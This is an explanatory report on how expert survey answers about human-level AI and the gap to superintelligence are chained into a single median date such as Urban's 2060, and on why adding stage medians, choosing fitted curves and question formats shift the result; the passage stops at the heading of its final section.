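# Combining Expert Forecasts into a Single Median Date for Superintelligence

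## How two survey questions became the date 2060

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Because nobody has built such a system, forecasters have no past cases to work from, and people who want a date have mostly turned to expert opinion. This practice goes back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

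Most pollsters since Michie have also asked about human-level AI. Those who include superintelligence tend to ask how soon it would follow human-level AI. Their polls give a date for human-level AI and a separate estimate of the gap, the time between the two. A writer who wants a single year for superintelligence can add the gap to the date. This report calls the addition "chaining" and the resulting year a "composite date".

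The best-known composite date is 2060, which the blogger Tim Urban published in 2015. It is the sum of 2040 and 20 years, both based on one short questionnaire. Interpreting the sum correctly requires a few ideas from probability.

### Curves, quantiles and two kinds of median

Someone who is unsure when an event will happen can describe her uncertainty with a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. If she thinks the event may never happen, the curve levels off below 100%.

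She can use the curve to find the probability that the event will have happened by a given year, or the year when that probability reaches a given level. That year is called a quantile. Her 10% quantile is an early date by which she thinks the event probably won't have happened. Her 90% quantile is a late date by which she would be surprised if it hadn't. Her 50% quantile is her median date, by which she gives even odds that the event will have happened. This is a weaker claim than saying it will happen in that year, which she may well consider improbable.

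Survey authors rarely collect whole curves. They ask for two or three points on each. Suppose three respondents give these years for the arrival of some technology (the numbers are invented):

| | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 2025 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Respondent B | 2030 | 2035 | 2100 |
| Respondent C | 2035 | 2060 | 2080 |
| Survey median | 2030 | 2040 | 2080 |

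The middle column shows each person's median date. The survey median is the middle answer when all the answers to one question are put in order, which here is 2040. Extreme answers have little effect on it. If C had written 2500 instead of 2060 (and a still later year for 90%), the survey median would still be 2040, but the average of the three dates would rise from 2045 to about 2192.

No respondent holds the forecast in the bottom row, which combines 2030 from B, 2040 from A and 2080 from C. The survey median of the 50% answers also doesn't measure how unsure anyone is. It would still be 2040 if A, B and C had each been certain of their middle date to within a year.

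### The survey of 2012–13

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford, sent their questionnaire to four groups. They told recipients in the invitation that Bostrom would use the results in the book he was writing, *Superintelligence* (2014). They received 43 answers from the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 72 from the 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser name for AI of roughly human ability). Another 26 came from about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 from 100 of the most-cited living authors in the field. In total, 549 invitations produced 170 responses, a rate of 31%.

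The 170 responses may come from slightly fewer than 170 people. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom sent them the questionnaire once but counted their answers in each group. The sample also leans towards people who already knew the pollsters, since 115 of the responses came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted.

Self-selection may also have skewed the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey's dates would be too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but Müller and Bostrom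 concede that three answers are too few to settle the matter.

The two authors coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for human-level AI to avoid words such as "singularity" that respondents would associate with a particular camp. They defined it as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Before asking for dates, they had respondents pick the research approaches most likely to lead to HLMI, partly to make them think about what achieving it would involve.

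In the next question, about timing, respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and state "by what year" they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

The question about superintelligence started from a different assumption, "that such HLMI will at some point exist". Respondents picked a percentage from a menu for how likely it was that, within 2 years of that point and within 30 years of it, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The copy of the online form in the paper's appendix has "any human" where the main text has "every human".

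Across all four groups, the median dates for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, excluding respondents who ticked "never". The average date for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years after the median, because a few respondents named very remote years and nobody could offset them by naming a year before 2012. The median estimates for superintelligence were a 10% chance within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. The averages were 19% and 62%, so the choice between median and average matters here too. The groups gave different answers, and differed most about the gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

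For HLMI, respondents received probabilities and supplied years, but for superintelligence they received years and supplied probabilities. The results therefore contain a 50% date for HLMI but no 50% figure for the gap between HLMI and superintelligence, and no respondent gave a date for superintelligence.

Müller and Bostrom did not calculate a single median date for superintelligence. They came closest when they wrote that experts think it "is likely to come in a few decades". They asked readers to treat the results with some caution, and wrote that they had aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

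### Urban's calculation

Urban discussed the survey in the second of two long posts on AI for his blog, Wait But Why, and reworded its terms for a general audience. He replaced HLMI with AGI, which he defined as AI "at least as intellectually capable as a human, across the board", and defined superintelligence as AI "way smarter than any human, across the board". Both definitions are more sweeping than the survey's, which refer to "most" professions. He also described the respondents as hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences, but the survey received 170 responses, and 55 of them came from the Greek association and the list of most-cited authors, not from conferences.

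For the first stage, Urban used the survey median of 2040 and called it the "realistic" year, alongside an "optimistic" 2022 and a "pessimistic" 2075. He found support in James Barrat's poll at an AGI conference, where 42% of participants expected AGI by 2030 and another 25% by 2050. Barrat's question, as Urban reports it, concerned only AGI, so the poll can support the 2040 date but not any estimate of what comes after AGI.

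For the second stage, Urban needed the length of transition that the median participant would have considered 50% likely. He acknowledged that the survey data did not include this, and estimated 20 years "for ballpark purposes", based on the 10% likelihood given to a transition within 2 years and the 75% given to one within 30. He added the 20 years to 2040 to get 2060, which was 45 years away when he wrote.

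He cautioned that all these statistics are speculative and represent only the centre of opinion in the expert community. He nevertheless concluded that a large portion of the people who know the most about the topic would agree that 2060 is a very reasonable estimate. This goes further than his evidence, because the survey did not present respondents with 2060, or any other year for superintelligence, and so did not measure how many would have accepted it.

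Urban could also have chosen a gap quite different from 20 years. The two medians establish only that the middle respondent's own 50% point for the gap lies somewhere between 2 and 30 years. Adding those limits to 2040 gives composite dates from 2042 to 2070 (own arithmetic). Urban's choice falls well inside this 28-year range, but the range reflects only the missing answer about the gap and does not include any uncertainty about HLMI itself.

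### The AI Impacts surveys

Later surveys had a larger sample and a similar pair of questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which HLMI reaches 50% | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 / 30 years of HLMI |
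|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 10% / 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 10% / 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% / 60% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | no figure |

The results for 2016 to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They drew respondents from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers found e-mail addresses for 20,066 people who had published at those six venues in the previous year, reached 18,459 of them and offered each a $50 reward. About 15% replied. That is half the response rate of the 2012–13 survey, but the organisers compiled this list from publications rather than from their own conferences.

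AI Impacts kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning. In its surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it. "Every task" is much more demanding than "most human professions", and a machine that works "at least as well as a typical human" might not qualify simply because it isn't cheaper than human workers. The 2040 date from the older survey and the 2047 date from the 2023 survey therefore refer to different events.

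The two surveys also calculated their median dates differently. Müller and Bostrom put everyone's 50% dates in order and took the middle one. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average curve reaches 50%. The first method gives the middle person's date and the second gives the median of a blended forecast, so the results can differ even for the same set of answers.

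The dates in the table barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. Some accounts give 2059 for 2022, the date in Grace's preliminary report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). She also pointed out that the expected wait can shrink substantially while the date barely changes. A forecast of 2061 made in 2016 is 45 years away, and a forecast of 2059 made in 2022 is 37 years away, so the wait fell by eight years while the date moved by only two. The later figure for 2022, 2060, matches Urban's by coincidence. In the 2022 survey it is the date for HLMI, and superintelligence would come later still.

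AI Impacts ran the most recent round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The HLMI date moved earlier again, to 2042. The organisers warn that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey gets its names. Portfolio reports no answers about the gap, so this section uses the 2023 answers instead.

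In 2023 AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents about superintelligence, and 282 answered. They were asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years. "Vastly better" meant vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. AI Impacts reports medians of 10% and 60%. The 2-year median is the same as in the older survey, and the 30-year median is 15 points lower.

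Another 298 respondents answered a related question, on whether global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. Their median probabilities were higher, at 20% within 2 years and 80% within 30. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same medians for the 2016 round. Because these figures are about technological progress in general, treating them as forecasts of superintelligence would make the estimated gap between HLMI and superintelligence too short.

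The 2016 round is the only one in which chaining needs no guess about the gap, because the median respondent gave superintelligence exactly a 50% chance within 30 years. Urban's method therefore yields 2061 + 30 = 2091 (own arithmetic). Two surveys three or four years apart lead to composite dates three decades apart, but their definitions, samples and statistics all differ. A single year hides these differences, and AI Impacts advises avoiding one where possible. Its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, instead of the median date alone. Grace and colleagues also caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are evidence but not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

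### The steps inside "2040 + 20"

Urban's sum fits on one line because it leaves four steps unstated.

1. It guesses a curve. The survey supplies two points for the gap, 10% at 2 years and 75% at 30, and the 20 is an estimate of where a curve through them would cross 50%.

2. It adds medians as if they were fixed lengths of time, like the two legs of a train journey. But 2040 and 20 are halfway points of uncertain quantities, and the halfway point of a total need not equal the total of the halfway points.

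3. It treats two questions as one path. Respondents dated HLMI on the assumption that science continues undisturbed, and they could answer "never". They then judged the gap on the assumption that HLMI does arrive, without being told when. To join the answers is to suppose that the HLMI of the first question is the starting point of the second, and that the wait afterwards is the same whether HLMI comes in 2025 or in 2090.

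4. It treats many people as one. The 2040 is the middle of one ordering of the respondents, and the 10% and 75% are the middles of two others. Those who expect HLMI early may also be those who expect a short gap, or they may not; three separate medians carry no trace of it. The "median expert" who believes in 2040, and then in another 20 years, may be nobody in particular.

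## Turning a few survey answers into a probability curve

Urban's 20-year estimate relies on a probability curve that nobody specified. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median responses gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30. These figures allow a median gap of anywhere from 2 to 30 years. Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about how the probability rises between those two points.

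### The median gap under different curves

The simplest assumption is that the probability rises by the same amount every year. Between year 2 and year 30 it climbs 65 percentage points in 28 years, or 2.32 points a year. It starts at 10% and needs another 40 points to reach 50%:

40 ÷ 2.32 = 17.2 years

2 + 17.2 = 19.2 years

The median gap is then about 19 years, close to Urban's 20 (own arithmetic, like the other gaps calculated below).

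A straight line makes a gap of 28 to 29 years as likely as one of 3 to 4 years. Someone with little idea how long a process will take may instead think in multiples, believing it could easily last half or twice as long as her best guess. The lognormal curve expresses this kind of uncertainty by assuming that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Two points are enough to determine the curve.

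1. The natural logarithms of 2 and 30 are 0.693 and 3.401, which are 2.708 apart.
2. A normal distribution reaches 10% at 1.282 standard deviations below its middle and 75% at 0.674 above it. These points are 1.956 standard deviations apart.
3. One standard deviation is therefore 2.708 ÷ 1.956 = 1.384.
4. The middle lies 1.282 standard deviations above the logarithm of 2, at 0.693 + 1.282 × 1.384 = 2.467.
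5. Converting back from logarithms gives e^2.467 = 11.8 years.

A third candidate is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the time until a component fails. It allows the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, to rise or fall steadily. Fitted to the two survey answers, the curve gives a nearly constant chance of between 4% and 5% a year and a median gap of about 14 years. As a rough check without the formula, a 75% chance within 30 years leaves a 25% chance that the event hasn't happened by then. Reaching 25% takes two halvings, so at a constant yearly chance each halving takes 15 years, and the median is the first halving.

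| Curve | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Median gap | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 29% | 52% | 19 years | 36 years |
| Weibull | 39% | 61% | 14 years | 51 years |
| Lognormal | 45% | 65% | 12 years | 70 years |

Urban's method would turn these medians into composite dates of 2059, 2054 and 2052.

Of the three curves, the lognormal has the latest 90% point and the earliest median. All three leave 25% of the probability for the years after year 30, but the lognormal spreads it thinly over many decades. A smooth curve that is so flat after year 30 has already been flattening for some time before then, so most of its 65-point climb from year 2 to year 30 comes early in that period. It therefore crosses 50% sooner than a straight line between the same endpoints.

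The tail and the median are linked in this way because the curves are smooth, but people's real opinions may not be. Someone might think that superintelligence will either follow HLMI almost immediately or take about 25 years because it requires new factories and power stations. Her median could then be close to 25 years, no matter how long her tail is.

A normal curve fitted to the gap itself, rather than to its logarithm, has a median of 20 years, which is Urban's figure. But it also gives superintelligence about an 8% chance of arriving before HLMI, which makes no sense because a waiting time can't be negative.

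The choice of curve matters less when one of the answers is close to 50%. For the 2023 AI Impacts medians, 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30, the straight line gives 24 years, the Weibull 21 and the lognormal 19. That is a range of five years, compared with seven for the older survey. Among the most-cited authors in the older survey, the medians for the same two periods were 5% and 50%, so the gap is 30 years and no curve is needed. Using this group instead of the whole sample changes the gap more than switching between the three curves does.

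### If some of the remaining 25% means "never"

A respondent who gives superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI may assign the other 25% to a later arrival or to it never arriving. The question about the gap between the two had no "never" box, so the answers don't distinguish these views.

The straight-line estimate stays the same either way, because it uses nothing beyond year 30, but the lognormal estimate changes. If 10 of the 25 points mean "never", the curve levels off at 90%, and the two answers have to be divided by 0.9 before the steps above apply. They become 11.1% and 83.3%, and the median is now where the rescaled curve reaches 50 ÷ 0.9 = 55.6%. The median gap falls from 11.8 years to 10.8, or to 8.8 if 20 of the 25 points mean "never".

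A higher probability that superintelligence never arrives produces a shorter gap, because the curve must still match the survey answer of 75% by year 30. If "never" takes up most of the remaining 25%, little is left for later arrivals, so the curve must come close to its ceiling within 30 years.

Allowing for "never" also means that the median gap can be defined in two ways. In the first example, the total probability of superintelligence reaches 50% after 10.8 years, but among only the cases in which it arrives, the median is 9.1 years. Anyone who adds a median gap to an HLMI date should say which definition they used.

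### How AI Impacts fits its curves

AI Impacts has a similar problem with HLMI itself. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, another standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers. The respondents only enter numbers and never see the curve.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, called shape and scale. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape determines how the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, changes over time. At a shape of 1 this chance is constant, above 1 it starts at zero and climbs towards a limit, and below 1 it starts high and falls. Every gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and keeps rising towards 100%. For the gap in the 2012–13 survey, a gamma curve would give a median of between 14 and 15 years, close to the Weibull's.

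A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. The fitting program therefore searches for the curve that minimizes the sum of squared errors. This works well for typical answers. In 2023, the median answers from respondents who supplied years were a 10% chance of HLMI in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years reaches 10% after 4.9 years and 88% after 50 (own arithmetic).

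The fit is worse for less typical answers. AI Impacts checked the fits in its 2024 reanalysis and found that a poorly fitting curve tends to match two answers closely and miss the third by a wide margin. The worst miss is always at the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

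The cause is squared error, the rule for measuring misses. It treats a miss of 10 percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the curve, although moving from 90% to almost 100% removes nearly all of a person's doubt and moving from 50% to 60% changes little. The reanalysis found extremely poor fits in more than 15% of cases. It also found that using a better rule, or more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, hardly changes the combined forecast. The published 50% dates therefore don't depend much on the gamma curve, but an individual's fitted chance of a very late arrival does.

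The gamma curve is least suited to people who think HLMI may never come, because it assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to answers from a 2019 survey. They acknowledge that some respondents may not share this assumption and advise readers to remember this when looking at the far end of the curve.

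In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and they report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. But suppose a respondent answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve follows her first two answers and is practically at 100% long before year 100 million (own reasoning). That is only 10 percentage points above her third answer, so the program accepts the curve, even though it doesn't reflect her doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive.

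### Asking for probabilities or asking for years

How the organisers ask the question affects the result much more than how they fit the curve. In the 2023 survey, they randomly assigned each respondent to one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last period was 50 years. This discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it for consistency.) In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until the probability of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

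The combined curve reached 50% after 34 years for the 837 people who gave probabilities, and after 17 years for the 875 who gave years. Counting from 2023, the median dates are 2057 and 2040, and the published 2047 blends the two. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Those surveys can still be compared fairly because both used both formats.

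The difference is already present in the raw answers that AI Impacts tabulated, so curve fitting didn't cause it. Among respondents who supplied years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the other format, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40 years, which is twice as long in both cases.

The effect appears in other surveys too. Grace and colleagues found later forecasts from the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They found that asking for years led to timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities. When they considered respondents' backgrounds and the features of the survey together, the question format was the only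 significant predictor of timeline length.

Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference. The fixed-probabilities format may be leading respondents towards an answer. Asking how many years it will take for HLMI to become 90% likely implies that it will become 90% likely, and a sceptic has to reject that premise by writing "never". In the other format, she can enter a low number. The raw answers fit this explanation. Among respondents who supplied years, no more than about 15% said HLMI would take more than 20 years to become 10% likely. Among those who supplied probabilities, at least 15% gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less even within 40 years.

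Respondents may also take cues from the numbers in the question. Someone who sees periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread her probabilities across them, giving the first period a low probability. Someone who has to name the years herself may start from a round number in the near future and not move far enough from it.

Some respondents may have misread the fixed-years question. It asks for cumulative probabilities, so the figure for 20 years should include the chance that HLMI arrives in the first 10. A person who treats the three answers as shares of 100% will enter figures that are too low for the later years, which makes HLMI look further off than that person expects. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100% if the same person had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over time, an obvious error. Someone who misread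 the question but never gave falling probabilities would have stayed in the data. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations for AI forecasts.

Research on eliciting probabilities slightly favours the fixed-years format. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, had participants describe their uncertainty about a quantity in two ways. They gave values of the quantity by comparing them with a fixed probability, shown on a wheel, and gave probabilities by comparing them with fixed values, which corresponds to the fixed-years format. The second method was slightly but consistently more accurate and precise, and produced fewer self-contradictory sets of answers. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

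This is a weak reason to lean towards the later HLMI date. The advantage was small, and participants reached their answers through comparisons, while AI Impacts' respondents type three numbers into boxes. Accuracy can also be measured only for quantities whose true value is known, and a method that works well for those may work less well for an unprecedented technology decades away.

AI Impacts uses both formats and combines the answers. In its *FAQ* on methods (2025), Grace lists inconsistency between question framings first among the survey's serious limitations and describes using several framings as a way to mitigate it. Combining the answers prevents either format from determining the result alone, but their midpoint isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either answer. The reanalysis mentions a more radical interpretation, that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or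 unstable". If so, many respondents have no settled probability curve in mind and construct one when they see the question.

The two formats also complicate a composite date, because Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities for HLMI and fixed years for the gap. If the format affects both questions in the same way, their HLMI date of 2040 is earlier, and their gap longer, than the other format would have produced. The two errors would partly cancel in the sum, but nobody knows by how much, because neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts have asked about the gap in both formats.

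## Why the medians of two stages do not simply add

A forecaster may have settled on one probability curve for the arrival of HLMI and another for the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. She can still get the wrong date for superintelligence by adding the two medians.

A small example with invented numbers shows how. The forecaster thinks each stage will take 5, 10 or 20 years, with equal probability. She also thinks the stages are independent, meaning that the length of the first tells her nothing about the length of the second. Each stage has a median of 10 years. Together they can play out in nine equally likely ways, with these total lengths:

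| | Second stage: 5 years | Second stage: 10 years | Second stage: 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: 5 years | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| First stage: 10 years | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| First stage: 20 years | 25 | 30 | 40 |

In order, the totals are 10, 15, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30 and 40. Their median is 25 years, although the medians of the two stages add up to 20. Only four of the nine totals are 20 years or less.

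The medians don't simply add because the stage lengths are skewed. A stage can run 10 years over its median but only 5 years under it, so a short stage can't make up for a long one.

Unlike medians, means always add if they exist, whatever the shape of the curves and however closely the stages are linked. Here the mean of each stage is 11.7 years, and the mean of the nine totals is 23.3, which is exactly twice as much before rounding.

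A forecaster who gives superintelligence even a 1% chance of never arriving has no finite mean date. A long tail can also make the mean unhelpful. The lognormal curve fitted to the gap answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey has a median of 11.8 years and a mean of about 31 (own calculation, as are those below without a named source). Forecasters therefore have good reason to report medians, but adding the medians of two stages does not generally give the median of the total.

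The same mistake is common in project planning. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, describes ten similar software tasks, each with a median of about 18 working hours and a mean of 20. Together, the ten tasks have an 80% chance of taking more than 180 hours. He also collected estimates from 44 software companies and found only two that calculated means before adding. In his data from 42 real projects, adding medians would have put the total 21% too low.

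### Two cases in which medians do add

The medians of two stages add if the stages are independent and both curves are symmetric, so that a stage is as likely to be five years late as five years early. The median of a symmetric curve equals its mean. The sum of two independent symmetric stages is also symmetric, so its median equals its mean, which is the sum of the two stages' means and therefore of their medians.

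The survey answers aren't symmetric. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 10% date for HLMI is 18 years before the median and the 90% date is 35 years after it. The gap between HLMI and superintelligence is probably even more lopsided, since it can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit.

Medians also add if the lengths of the two stages are perfectly rank-correlated. If HLMI arrives at the forecaster's 30% date, the gap also has its 30% length, and likewise for every other percentage. In the example above, 5 years would always go with 5, 10 with 10 and 20 with 20. The only possible totals would be 10, 20 and 40 years, with a median of 20.

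*Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (Hanbali, Linders and Dhaene, 2025) gives the general result, which is standard in insurance mathematics. Under perfect rank order, every quantile of the sum is the sum of the matching quantiles, whatever the shape of the curves. The 10% and 90% points therefore add, just as the medians do.

The rule fails if the order is perfectly reversed, so that the longest first stage goes with the shortest second stage. In the example, the totals would then be 25, 20 and 25, with a median of 25.

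Urban's sum of 2040 and 20 years is therefore valid if a later arrival of HLMI always comes with a longer wait for superintelligence, a strong assumption that he didn't state.

### Combining whole curves

The correct method for independent stages is called convolution. It goes through every possible length of the first stage, works out how much time would be left, and asks how likely the second stage is to fit into it. It then adds up the answers, weighting each by the probability of that first-stage length:

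P(total ≤ t) = Σ P(first stage = x) × P(second stage ≤ t − x)

The sum runs over all values of x, and for smooth curves it becomes an integral. In the example with t = 20 years, a first stage of 5 years leaves 15, and the second stage fits in two cases out of three. A first stage of 10 years leaves 10, and the chance is again two in three. A first stage of 20 years leaves no time. The total probability is 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 0 = 4/9, which matches the count from the table.

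The exponential is the simplest skewed curve that could describe a real waiting time. Under it, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening every year. Suppose two independent stages each follow an exponential with a median of 10 years, or about a 6.7% chance a year.

1. The mean of an exponential curve is its median divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so each stage has a mean of 10 ÷ 0.693 = 14.4 years.
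2. Let a be the elapsed time divided by 14.4. The probability that the first stage is still unfinished is e^−a. The probability that the first is finished but the second isn't is a × e^−a.
3. Both stages are therefore complete with probability 1 − e^−a × (1 + a).
4. This reaches 50% when a = 1.678, or after 1.678 × 14.4 = 24.2 years.

The combined median is about 24 years, not 20, and the chance that both stages are complete within 20 years is only 40%.

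The error grows with the number of stages. The medians of four such stages add up to 40 years, but their combined median is about 53 years, and the chance of completing all four within 40 years is 30%. If a forecaster divides the path to superintelligence into more milestones and adds up their medians, the resulting date will be even earlier relative to her own beliefs.

An approximation confirms both results. The sum of identical exponential stages follows a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the number of stages. Its median has no exact formula, but *Analytic and optimized approximations to the median of the gamma distribution* (2026) notes that the median approaches the shape parameter minus one third as that parameter grows. With a mean of 14.4 years per stage, the median is about 1.67 × 14.4 = 24.0 years for two stages and 3.67 × 14.4 = 52.9 years for four.

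### Adding the early and late dates

Adding the stages' 10% points to get an early date and their 90% points to get a late one gives too wide a range if the stages are independent. Each exponential stage above has a 10% point of 1.5 years and a 90% point of 33.2 years.

| | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two stages' points | 3.0 years | 20.0 years | 66.4 years |
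| Convolution | 7.7 years | 24.2 years | 56.1 years |

The range from 3 to 66 years contains about 92% of the probability, although it looks as if it should contain 80%. For a total of 3 years, both stages have to be very quick, and if they are independent, both fall within their fastest tenth only 1% of the time. More often, a quick stage is combined with an ordinary or slow one, so the extremes partly cancel.

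High and low outcomes in the two stages cancel less if the same causes affect both. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the US government's audit office, makes this point about budgets. If the parts of a programme tend to be expensive together or cheap together, a very high or very low total becomes more likely. A simulation that leaves out this link lets low draws offset high ones more often than they would in reality.

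Four of the companies in Jørgensen's sample added up all their minimum estimates and all their maximum estimates. The resulting ranges may still have been too narrow, because people tend to make the individual ranges too narrow. In an earlier study by Jørgensen, software professionals gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, but the ranges contained the true figure about 30% of the time. Adding the minimums and maximums widens the total range, but by an amount unrelated to how overconfident the forecaster was.

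### One person's forecast from 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander has published a forecast detailed enough for the full calculation. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

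He then gave separate gaps for several later milestones. The most demanding is what he calls "Bostromian superintelligence", an AI that could make a century's worth of normal technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gave a 25% chance that it would arrive within 2 years after AGI, 50% within 10, and 75% within 50.

Adding the medians gives 2034 + 10 = 2044. We can estimate the combined median under independence by dividing each forecast into four equally likely quarters and representing each quarter by one value near its middle.

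- For AGI, the first quarter has to fall in 2026 or 2027, so 2027 can represent it. The second and third are represented by 2030 and 2039, roughly halfway between the published dates. The last quarter has no upper limit, and 2060 is a guess.
- For the gap, each of Alexander's three answers is five times the one before, so all three lie exactly on a lognormal curve. The middles of its quarters are about 1, 5, 21 and 156 years.

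| AGI arrives | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 21 years | Gap of 156 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2048 | 2183 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2051 | 2186 |
| 2039 | 2040 | 2044 | 2060 | 2195 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2065 | 2081 | 2216 |

Eight of the sixteen dates are 2051 or earlier, and eight are 2060 or later. The median is therefore about 2056, halfway between those two dates and twelve years later than the 2044 we get by adding the medians. The two least certain inputs, 2060 and 156 years, could be much larger without changing this result. A finer grid gives about 2054, so the calculation supports no more precise an answer than the mid-2050s. The probability of superintelligence by 2044 is only a little over one in three.

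The difference is this large because Alexander's forecast for the gap has such a long tail. He also forecast an easier milestone, AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with gaps of 1, 4 and 10 years for the same three probabilities. For that milestone, adding the medians gives 2038, and assuming independence gives about 2043.

Alexander offered what he called a modal scenario instead of adding his medians, with AGI in 2031 and Bostromian superintelligence around the late 2030s. A modal scenario is the most likely course of events, and when a curve has a long tail of later dates, the most likely date comes before the median. A reader could fairly take the late 2030s, 2044 or the mid-2050s from the same post. Only the mid-2050s is an estimate of when superintelligence becomes as likely as not, and only if the two stages are independent.

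### Multiplying probabilities instead

Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He also gave a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, would be shorter than 3 years. A commenter on the post multiplied these probabilities and concluded that AI had a 1/16 chance of taking over half of knowledge work by 2030.

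If the stages are independent, 1/16 (6.25%) is the probability that AGI arrives by 2027 and the diffusion gap is under 3 years. But the total must also include other ways AI could reach the same point by 2030, for instance if AGI arrived in 2028 and spread within two years. If both curves rise evenly between Alexander's figures, AGI has a 10.7% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, and the diffusion gap then has on average a 12.5% chance of being short enough. This adds 1.3 percentage points, for a total of about 7.6%.

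The assumption of independence affects the result much more than the missing routes do. If the two stages were in perfect rank order, the quarter of cases with AGI by 2027 would be the same quarter in which the diffusion gap is under 3 years, and the probability of completing both stages by 2030 would be 25%. Someone who adds the two 25% points and calls 2030 the 25% date is assuming perfect rank order, probably without noticing.

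### Recalculating 2060

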